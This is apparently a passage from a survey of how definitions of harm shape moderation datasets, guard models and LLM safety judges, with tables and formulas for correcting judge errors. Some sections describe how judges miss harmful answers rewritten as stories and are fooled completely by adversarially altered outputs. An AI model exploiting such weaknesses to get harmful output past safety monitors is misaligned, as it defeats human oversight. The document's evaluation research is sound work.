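The two policies in this example are invented, as are the answers below, which are simplified to yes or no. Policy A prohibits insulting any group or calling for violence against it. Policy B prohibits calls for violence against anyone, and every kind of attack on groups that are not historically dominant.

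| Comment | Target | Attack | Insult | Violence | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women can't drive." | Women | Yes | Yes | No | Harmful | Harmful |
| "Men can't drive." | Men | Yes | Yes | No | **Harmful** | **Not harmful** |
| "Immigrants get flats that should go to locals." | Immigrants | Yes | No | No | **Not harmful** | **Harmful** |
| "Men deserve a beating." | Men | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful | Harmful |

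The policies disagree on two comments, in opposite directions, so no threshold on a single score could reproduce both policies' labels. If either policy changes, its owner can recompute the labels without new annotation, as long as the new rule uses the same components.

A classifier can also learn to predict the components. Kennedy and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict the answers to the questions, then calculated the score from them. These scores correlated at 0.84 with the annotators' scores, the same as when RoBERTa predicted the score directly. But a model trained on the corpus's final labels may not follow the definition. In Khurana and colleagues' tests, such models missed much of the hate against groups named in the definition.

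### Recent datasets

Newer datasets often label some components of harm separately, but one of those labels is still a verdict on whether the content is harmful. *AEGIS* (2026) describes STATE ToxiCN, a 2025 collection of 8,029 Chinese posts. Its annotations record a target, what the post says about it, whether this is hateful, and the group concerned. Someone could use these labels to apply a policy that protects fewer groups. A policy that defines hatefulness differently would need new labels, because the existing ones already include a judgement of what is hateful.

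The order of the annotation questions also affects which policies a dataset can supply labels for. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators first sorted tweets into hate, offensive and neutral according to Twitter's policy, then marked only the hateful ones as violent or non-violent. A violent threat against people outside the protected groups would be labelled only as offensive. The dataset suits a study of how Twitter enforced its policy, but it can't supply labels for a policy that prohibits all violent threats. If annotators had answered the question about violence for every tweet, the dataset could have served both purposes.

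### The price of components

Component labels cost more to collect. Kennedy and colleagues paid 11,143 annotators $7 each to label 26 comments, for a total of about $78,000. The median time was 49 minutes, or nearly two minutes per comment. The researchers then excluded 32% of the annotators, for reasons such as careless answers or a location outside the United States.

People also disagree about the components of a verdict. "Does this comment dehumanise the group?" is narrower than "Is this hate speech?", but answering it still requires judgement. Kennedy and colleagues had to combine some answer options because annotators didn't distinguish between them consistently. Splitting a verdict doesn't settle disagreement, but it shows where people disagree, which helps a team improve its instructions.

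The components must also cover every distinction a later policy makes. The corpus has no question about the speaker, so nobody can use its labels to exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group. Its list of groups also leaves out political ones. An annotator who followed the instructions would mark "Greens are vermin" as about none of the listed groups, and would then not be shown the question about dehumanisation. A team that later decided to count political hate would have to pay for new annotation.

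## How guard models and safety judges carry one definition into an evaluation

Many of the safety judges that score chatbots' answers in evaluations are guard models, such as WildGuard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which can also screen live conversations. Each model was trained on data labelled under some list of harms, so an evaluator who picks one also picks its definition of harm, perhaps without having read it.

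### One answer under three lists of harms

Several guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, follow the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi et al., 2026) summarises this taxonomy in 12 categories, from violent crimes to sexual content. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) uses 15 categories for the GuardZoo benchmark. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) summarises WildGuard's list in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

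The table applies the three lists to invented chatbot answers. The verdicts are interpretations of category names and short definitions, so a trained annotator might decide differently.

| The chatbot's answer | MLCommons | GuardZoo | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct dose of a prescription drug, with no advice to see a doctor | **Unsafe** (specialised advice) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Takes a side in a dispute over immigration policy | Allowed | **Possibly unsafe** (controversial topics and politics) | Allowed |
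| Writes an explicit love scene between adults | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A guard model that follows the MLCommons list should flag the first answer, which would be marked wrong on a test set labelled under either of the other lists. MLCommons may treat such advice as safe if it tells the user to seek professional help, so adding one sentence to the answer could reverse the verdict.

Abdelnasser and colleagues left specialised advice out of their Arabic benchmark because current guard models can't reliably check for disclaimers. That is a sensible measurement decision, but it changes what "safe" means in the results, since a chatbot could routinely give medical advice without disclaimers and still get the same score.

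Qwen3Guard, a guard model family from Alibaba, has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which the MLCommons list lacks. When Abdelnasser and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to suggest categories for one of their source datasets, human reviewers found that prompts in that category consistently fitted "defamation" and moved them there. Qwen3Guard also has three verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe), while Llama Guard 4 has two. Anyone comparing the two models has to decide how to count "controversial" verdicts, and that decision can change the share counted as harmful.

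The gaps are wider in specialised fields. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains, including finance, law and human resources. Language models then wrote texts that break a rule and matching texts that follow it. On the finance texts, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the violations and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. Azure's service did catch 13% of the violations in social media messages, which suggests that the classifier was not simply broken. Much of the gap may come from what each product is meant to cover.

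### GuardZoo puts nine sources under one taxonomy

Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo because existing safety datasets cover different harms under inconsistent names. They took 32,460 conversations from nine sources, including WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and relabelled them all under their 15 categories.

Three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each labeled every conversation safe or unsafe and named the categories it violated. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 conversations (62%), and those labels became final. Human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

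The 38% of cases in which the models disagreed were not necessarily disagreements about safety, because the models could all call a conversation unsafe and still differ over one category. This can happen easily, since 35% of the unsafe conversations belong in two or more categories. The accepted labels also deserve some caution. Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but no annotator was asked to correct mistakes that all three models shared.

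The guard models were tested without further training and after fine-tuning on seven of the sources. The fine-tuned models were also tested on the two sources left out of fine-tuning, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. The scores are F1 on the unsafe class.

| Guard model | No fine-tuning, seven sources | Fine-tuned, seven sources | Fine-tuned, two held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
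| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. Between 57% and 60% of the conversations from the seven sources are unsafe (a range that follows from the published totals and scores), so a program that flagged everything would score about 0.74. Llama Guard 3 scored lower than that before fine-tuning. Naming the right category was much harder for the untuned models, whose macro F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.41, at least partly because most of them had been trained on other lists of categories.

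Earlier cross-dataset matrices could not explain losses like the drop in the last column. Here, the held-out conversations went through the same relabelling under the same taxonomy, so a difference between written definitions can't account for much of the drop. The remaining possible causes are differences in the texts and in the base rates.

The published figures allow a rough split between the two. Accuracy and F1 together give the share of all texts that a model correctly flagged:

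TP share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

This calculation gives 5.4% for Qwen3Guard-8B on the held-out sources, where its accuracy was 81.5%. The same calculation across all the tested models puts the unsafe share of the held-out conversations between 15% and 24%, far below the share in the other seven sources. If Qwen3Guard-8B had kept its error rates, this change in base rate alone would have lowered its F1 from 0.91 to between 0.6 and 0.7. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored in that range.

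Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell much further because it caught only about a quarter to a third of the unsafe conversations from the two held-out sources, compared with over 95% of those from the seven sources used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught it features of those seven sources instead of the taxonomy. Mo and colleagues give no held-out scores for untuned models, so it isn't clear whether Qwen3Guard-8B would have done better on the held-out conversations without fine-tuning.

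The RouteGuard paper blames a related problem called task interference, in which one model has to learn conflicting boundaries for different kinds of harm. RouteGuard instead sends each conversation to one or more of five small specialist models. On the held-out sources, it reached an F1 of 0.66, the same as the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, but it was better at naming categories (micro F1 of 0.53 against 0.46). Specialists seem to help with naming categories, but they did little to close the main gap.

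### Relabelling the hard prompts in WildGuardMix

WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset that other developers have reused. Ferrao and colleagues had six students relabel some of its prompts without seeing the original labels. The students received WildGuard's harm categories, wrote what they thought the user wanted, and rated each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers then reduced these ratings to two labels.

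| Original label | Students' label | Share of all relabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or harmful | The same | 72.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 15.2% |
| Harmful | Safe | 12.3% |

The figure gives 15.2% and 12.3% as percentages of all prompts, and its three numbers add up to 100. The paper's wording instead suggests that 15.2% is a share of the originally safe prompts and 12.3% a share of the originally harmful ones.

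More than a quarter of the labels changed in Ferrao and colleagues' study, but the study covered only hard cases from WildGuardMix. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data, applied them to the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 35% and 65%. The rate of changed labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower.

The students also disagreed with each other (kappa 0.55). If each of them called about half the prompts harmful, two students would label about 22% of prompts differently. The 27.5% disagreement with the original dataset is only slightly larger than we would expect from this noise. The earlier noise formula suggests that the underlying rules might differ on about 9% of these hard prompts.

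Some evidence suggests the new labels were better. Training the same model on the same prompts, but with the students' labels instead of the original ones, raised its average F1 on two other safety datasets from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, and it shows only that the students' rule was closer to the rules behind those two datasets.

One relabelled prompt, which asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, is marked "completely harmful" in the dataset. Under the MLCommons definition, hate speech must concern a protected attribute, and a hairy back is unlikely to be one. A judge following that definition would not flag the prompt, and an evaluation based on the students' labels would count this as a miss.

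### Judges that react to style

A judge can also apply its own definition inconsistently, giving different verdicts on the same content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 chatbot answers, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful. They had a language model rewrite the answers as bullet points, news and stories, then had people label the rewritten versions. The new labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases, so changing the style rarely changed whether people considered an answer harmful.

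Bullet points made little difference. Stories did more damage:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage rests on 50 answers, so one answer moves it by two points and the smaller changes mean little. HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more harmful answers when they were written as stories, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to 40% of requests, but one tends to answer in stories. At these error rates, the judge would rate 48% of the plain chatbot's answers as harmful and 34% of the other's.

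These were ordinary changes of style. When Eiras and colleagues instead altered the outputs to mislead the judges, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four in normal conditions, judged every harmful answer safe in two of their three tests. A high score on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence that a judge will withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

### An audit of outputs that a judge had already flagged

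*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger audit, with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four language models. It tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on answers to requests designed to get around a model's safety training. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy depended on the request, the type of harm, and which model had written the answer. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of the time on answers from a larger Gemma model. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%.

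The comparison with a coin flip covers only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which people rated alone to save labelling effort. This sample left out most plain refusals, which any judge should get right, so accuracy over a whole evaluation would be much higher. But the flagged answers make up the reported rate of harm, so errors on them directly affect that rate.

The second qualification is that the judges had their own rules for what counts as harmful, which could differ from the rule behind the human labels. The people in the audit counted an answer as harmful if the model had at least partly complied, even if the information was wrong and would fail in practice. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with the human labels on a compliant but useless answer, and the audit would record that as an error without separating it from real mistakes.

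Agreement among a panel of judges is weak evidence that they are right, though panels are a common remedy for unreliable judges. In the audit, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some requests. The GuardZoo labels decided by three language models alone could be wrong in the same way.

Agreement between judges can also vary a great deal within one study. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three judges on 200 answers in each of several scenarios. Mean kappa ranged from 0.89 for requests that mix languages to 0.44 for conversations in which a user presses the chatbot to agree, excluding one scenario with a perfect score that the researchers discount. In the conversations where the user pressed for agreement, two general language models agreed well with each other (0.80) but poorly with Llama Guard 3 (0.24 and 0.28). Different rules or chance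 could produce that pattern. One set of 200 answers from this scenario had only two that counted as unsafe, and with so few, a handful of verdicts can change kappa substantially.

The choice of judge affected the main conclusion of that study as well. Li and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. It beat a filter that searches for refusal phrases by about 0.39 in AUC, but performed about as well as the best safety judge. If they had compared the probe only with the filter, they could have reported a large advance.

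### Correcting a headline rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, the reported rate can be corrected. Let r be the share of outputs that the judge flags. The share that is really harmful, π, is

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimate of an unknown base rate described earlier also applies to a benchmark result. Suppose a judge flags 30% of a chatbot's outputs.

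| Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 50% |

In the first row, the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel, so the reported rate is about right. In the second, the judge misses half of the harmful outputs, and the true rate is 20 points above the reported one. ShieldGemma had this same sensitivity, 0.5, on the original answers in the test by Eiras and colleagues.

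The judge's error rates have to be measured on the outputs under evaluation, since they can change with the chatbot, its style and the type of harm. An evaluator therefore needs people to label a sample of this chatbot's outputs on these requests under the evaluation's own policy, including outputs that the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms but can't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. In the first row of the table, that method would give 23%, which leaves out missed harmful outputs that make up nearly 6% of all outputs.

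A small sample makes the corrected rate uncertain. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs, a measured specificity of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Even if the sensitivity of 0.8 were exact, the corrected rate could lie between 19% and 36%. An evaluator could not rank two chatbots with corrected rates of 25% and 30%.

No sample is large enough to correct for a very poor judge. On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the denominator is zero when accuracy is 50%. At 57%, the denominator is 0.14, and an error of one point in r becomes about seven points in π. If a judge performs like those in the audit, the correction can't fix its output, and people have to read the answers.

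Evaluations that sample many answers to each request often count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them, so false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In one comparison in the audit, the method that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it.

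### The correction doesn't choose the definition

The formula corrects a judge's errors against one set of human labels. If the labelers followed a policy that doesn't cover medical advice, the corrected rate leaves it out too, however accurate the judge is.

In this invented example, two chatbots answer the same requests, and people have checked every answer, so no judge errors remain.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
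|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful under the other MLCommons categories | 4% | 6% |
| Further answers with unqualified medical, legal or financial advice | 9% | 2% |
| Harmful if specialised advice counts | 13% | 8% |

Chatbot A is safer than B if specialised advice doesn't count as harmful, and the ranking reverses if it does. Both rankings are correct. A hospital would probably care about the second, and a company that uses the chatbot to write adventure games might care only about the first. A report with only one score for each chatbot would give them both the same ranking, even though they may need different ones.

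Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the rate under two or more reasonable definitions and publishing the full policy text for each. Fixing the definitions before seeing any results helps prevent a developer from picking the ones that make its model look best. If the labels record categories, as GuardZoo's do, the second rate may require only a recount. Otherwise, a judge has to apply the second policy, and may not adjust to it.

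The published record should also state the judge's name and exact version, the prompt it received, the threshold, and how verdicts such as "controversial" were handled. Giving only the name "Llama Guard" is too vague, as results from Kang and colleagues show.

| F1 on texts based on | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies of online communities | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
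| The EU's data protection law (GDPR) | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Each version did slightly better than the one before on community rules and far worse on data protection. Someone who replaced the second version with the fourth halfway through a series of tests could see the number of detected privacy violations fall almost to zero, even though the chatbot had not changed.

### Perspective, a scorer that changed without notice

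Llama Guard users can see its version number, but Google's free Perspective service, which much of the research on toxic language relied on for years, had none that users could hold fixed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, published no list of changes, and warned that it could not announce every update.

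*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) provides the best record of how Perspective's scores for the same text change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues took RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier, and scored it again in February 2023. The number of prompts above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

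The texts were the same, so the scorer's rule had changed, which is concept shift in the measuring instrument. The new rule may well have been better, since Jigsaw retrained the scorer partly to reduce known biases. But the same language model would have seemed less toxic if tested in 2023 than in 2020.

The effect soon reached public rankings. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new language models as they appear, kept each model's toxicity result from the day it was tested. When HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 of them, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its older outputs now received lower toxicity scores.

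A subtler error came from mixing versions of the classifier. Researchers often reused the published scores to divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic, then scored only the continuations with the newer version. Many of the "toxic" prompts would no longer have counted as toxic under that version, and they tended to produce milder text. Models therefore looked safer than they would have if the same version had scored both prompts and continuations.

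Hartmann and colleagues also found two gaps between what users believed they were measuring and what the service measured. Perspective's public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the annotation instructions required only one. Annotators could therefore label a rude joke toxic in the training data even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly the first 80 words of a long chatbot answer, and its documentation did not mention this limit.

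Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company stopped taking new access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore an old benchmark with Perspective, so new models can't be compared on equal terms with those already ranked by their Perspective scores.

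### Keeping a scorer fixed

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend dating every score, publishing the scored texts, and rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones. For a benchmark that keeps growing, they suggest a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the evaluator rescores whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, every earlier result needs rescoring. A control set can show that the scorer has changed, but evaluators need new human labels to determine whether the new verdicts are better.

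It is safer to use a scorer whose weights the evaluator can download and keep. A frozen scorer becomes outdated as language changes, so a judge from 2026 will miss code words that appear in 2028. It is still the right one for measuring whether chatbots have improved since 2026 by the 2026 standard, but an evaluator who wants to know how much harm they do now needs a current scorer and a new human-labeled sample.

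When one scorer replaces another, running both on the same outputs shows how much of any jump in scores comes from the replacement. After Perspective closes, a successor can still be compared with it on the 5.9 million texts, from 77 datasets, for which Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores. The comparison won't be possible on anything a chatbot writes after the closure.

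## Whether a classifier can follow a definition given as text

An ordinary harm classifier sees only the text it has to label, so a team that changes its definition of harm has to relabel data and train the classifier again. A *policy-conditioned classifier* also receives the written definition. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe its task as estimating the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P:

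p(y = 1 | C, P)

The developer combines an instruction, the policy and the content in one prompt, and flags the content if the model's probability that it violates the policy reaches a chosen threshold. The developer can change the definition of harm by editing the policy.

When the input includes the definition to apply, conflicting definitions no longer force the classifier's error to be at least λ. But this helps only if the definition affects the verdict. In *Define Your Terms*, Nghiem, Gupta and Morstatter (2024) gave a classifier the definitions of its labels during training but replaced them with a blank during testing. The definitions may have helped the classifier learn, but nobody could change its verdicts by editing them. Even a classifier that receives the definition in both training and testing may learn to ignore it, because most definitions give the same verdict on most texts.

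### How CoPE learns to read the policy

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a model of the same name that takes a policy and a text and outputs 0 or 1. It has 9 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. They designed the data so that the same text appears under several policies with contradictory labels, which means a model that ignores the policy can't label every example correctly.

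Suppose a text violates three of five policies. A model that ignores the policy can get at most three of the five labels right. More generally, if a share q of the policies prohibit a text, such a model's accuracy on it is at most max(q, 1 − q). A model can do better only by reading the policy. If a text gets the same label under every policy, a model can label it correctly without reading the policy, so the method depends on having many texts whose labels differ between policies.

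Chakrabarti and colleagues built the data in four steps:

1. They wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales.
2. They had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed the texts where the labels differed and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.
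3. They wrote four variants of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and worded each one differently.
4. In some areas, they made three to five smaller variants of each of these five policies, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. The rest of the wording stayed the same.

The second step matters because a model given a vague policy can rely on its general sense of what is offensive and still be right most of the time. The third step makes it harder for the model to succeed by recognising a policy's wording, and the fourth teaches it that a few words can determine the label.

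The table shows F1 scores. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have fixed lists of harms. A dash means that Chakrabarti and colleagues gave no score because the model's list didn't cover that area.

| Test data | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
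| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | – | 0.52 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS, an outside dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o, a much larger model, in every row. The researchers held back both texts and policy variants from training, so CoPE could not have memorised the answers. But the held-back variants came from the same families of policies as the training data, and the same GPT-4 tool supplied most of the labels. ETHOS came from another team, but the two models with fixed definitions score within two points of CoPE on it, so it can't show much about the ability to follow a policy.

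The method also requires policies that different readers apply in the same way. Davidson's definition of hate speech, which names no target groups, would probably fail that requirement. Before using CoPE, a team has to specify in writing details such as which groups the policy covers.

### Label names in the input

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts less text in the input. Its model receives a list of tasks and possible labels, called a schema, such as "prompt safety" with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The model reads the schema together with the text to be classified and scores every label in one pass. It has 0.3 billion parameters and averages an F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six much larger guard models. It runs up to 16 times faster than one of those six.

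Users can choose which of GLiGuard's tasks to run, but they probably cannot change what "unsafe" means. Zaratiana and colleagues trained the model on the WildGuard training data, where each text has one safety label under one definition. No text appeared with opposite labels under two schemas, so training did not penalise the model for learning WildGuard's definition and ignoring any other. Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests on alternative schemas to future work.

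### Precedents in place of a written policy

A policy can also take the form of decided cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. One model condenses each post into a structured summary that keeps suspicious phrases word for word. Another turns the summary into a vector, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of labeled cases. Among those that are similar enough to the post, the system picks the most common label. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

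Moderators change the policy by editing the labels in the library, without changing the models. To test this, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, sorted them into four levels of risk, and set aside 5,000 for testing. A policy revision with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives average recall over the four levels, in percent, calculated from the published scores.

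| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG (a fine-tuned model that also retrieves examples) | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Language model with examples from an unchanged library | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 | 50.1 |
| Language model with only the policy in its prompt | 49.8 | 46.1 |

The fine-tuned model did about as badly as one that ignored the revision. A classifier that was right on 77% of posts under the old policy and kept applying it would get about 61% right under the revised policy, plus a few of the relabelled posts by chance.

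CaseLaw's advantage comes partly from labels that people assigned under the new policy. Its library holds 40,000 cases, and about 8,000 of them received new labels if the changes were spread evenly. The language model with an unchanged library did not have these labels. The result shows that a team can update a system without retraining it, but the team still needs the new labels. Stored component labels could reduce the relabeling work if they cover the new exemptions.

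A classifier can also be given past decisions along with the written rules, since cases can settle what the wording leaves open. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on two models that read ordinary text but return only a choice or a score. They added decisions on similar cases to the rules and kept the list of possible answers fixed. One model, Jev, generally became better at picking the rule that a post had broken. The cases often changed how many posts the other model, Laya, flagged, but didn't make it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

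### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and later models

The best-known policy-conditioned classifiers are the two downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as trained to reason from a policy the user provides. In the test described in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, a model receives several policies at once and is counted as correct only if it labels the text correctly under every policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on this test and GPT-5 scored 43.2%.

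These scores look low because the test is strict. If a model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The lead over GPT-5 is small but notable for a smaller model. According to TechInformed, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the reasoning models can be too slow or expensive to run on everything.

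The gpt-oss-safeguard models show their reasoning, which lets a moderator see how they interpret a policy, but a model may quote the policy and still base its label on something else. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a different model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that kept longer explanations often wrote plausible reasons to fit the label.

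Reasoning also makes the probability less useful. The reasoning usually determines the label before the model produces it, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for each text and averaged the results.

Developers released more models of this kind in 2026, including Mistral's Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how to run it with the policy of the social network Bluesky. The model receives the full policy ten times, each time with a question about a different harm, and the post counts as safe if every score is below 0.5.

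### Thirteen judges under changed policies

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested directly whether safety judges follow a changed policy. They treat a verdict as the result of two steps. The judge j first reads a text x and estimates its category κ (such as self-harm) and its severity σ. It then applies the policy s to that estimate:

f_j(x | s) = g_j(h_j(x), s), where h_j(x) is the judge's estimate of (κ, σ)

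A request for help resources about self-harm, for example, belongs to the self-harm category and has low severity. The base policy in the study prohibits only high-severity content, so the request is safe. The same request, with the same description, would be unsafe under a policy that prohibits any mention of self-harm.

Steerability is the share of verdicts that change when policy s′ replaces policy s:

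Steer_j = (1/N) Σ 1{f_j(x_i | s′) ≠ f_j(x_i | s)}, summed over N texts

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the verdict changes and 0 otherwise. Alloula and colleagues compared the rate of verdict changes with the share of correct labels that changed. They could compute the new labels without further annotation because people had recorded each text's category and severity separately.

The 13 judges were ten general language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three safety models: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The main dataset contained 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, with chatbot answers. The judges worked under several policies:

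- The base policy prohibits high-severity misinformation, self-harm content, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence or hate.
- Variant A allows all self-harm content and prohibits all sexual content, even neutral information.
- Variant B prohibits any mention of the five categories.
- In a control condition, the judges received no policy.

Removing the base policy changed accuracy by at most about two points. The judges could evidently apply something close to that policy from their training alone, so a good score under it doesn't show that they used the policy's text.

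The classifiers changed about 5% of their verdicts on average under the new policies, when they should have changed more than 15%. Even if every change was correct, they missed at least two thirds of the required changes.

To find out why, Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "2" and "1" and removed all mention of safety from the prompt. Steerability more than doubled. The next table shows average balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers adapted the policy variants for SORRY-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers to unsafe requests.

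| Texts | Policy | "Safe" and "unsafe" | Classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Base | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| | Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| | Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual prompts with answers | Base | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| | Variant A | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| | Variant B | 68.4% | **49.4%** |
| SORRY-Bench answers | Base | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| | Variant A | 80.2% | 82.7% |
| | Variant B | 73.2% | 76.9% |

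The new labels helped a lot with variant A on prompts, but much less in most other rows. In one case, accuracy fell by 19 points, to chance. A judge that changes more verdicts can be wrong more often, because the flip rate includes changes in the wrong direction.

Alloula and colleagues conclude that the judges understood the policies but that safety training had given them a fixed meaning for "unsafe". The result for variant A supports this, but some of the improvement may come from the other prompt's clearer wording. The safety prompt defined severity levels and then prohibited one of them, while the other prompt stated directly which content belonged in each class.

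Most judges could also follow a deliberately absurd policy that made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. They scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Under the same policy, the correct verdict for the multilingual prompts was always "safe", even for prompts that are harmful by ordinary standards. Most judges applied the policy correctly here too, but the Claude models, Nemotron and Cohere's small Tiny Aya were wrong on more than 15% of the prompts.

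The judges used new facts better than new rules. On 194 English prompts that people wrote with slang and events from after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar term raised average F1 by 0.06, while an irrelevant explanation made little difference. An explanation affects how a judge interprets a text, while a policy affects how it classifies the text once interpreted. A judge's sensitivity to explanations did not predict its sensitivity to policies, and neither predicted its accuracy.

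### Why the good scores and the bad ones can both be right

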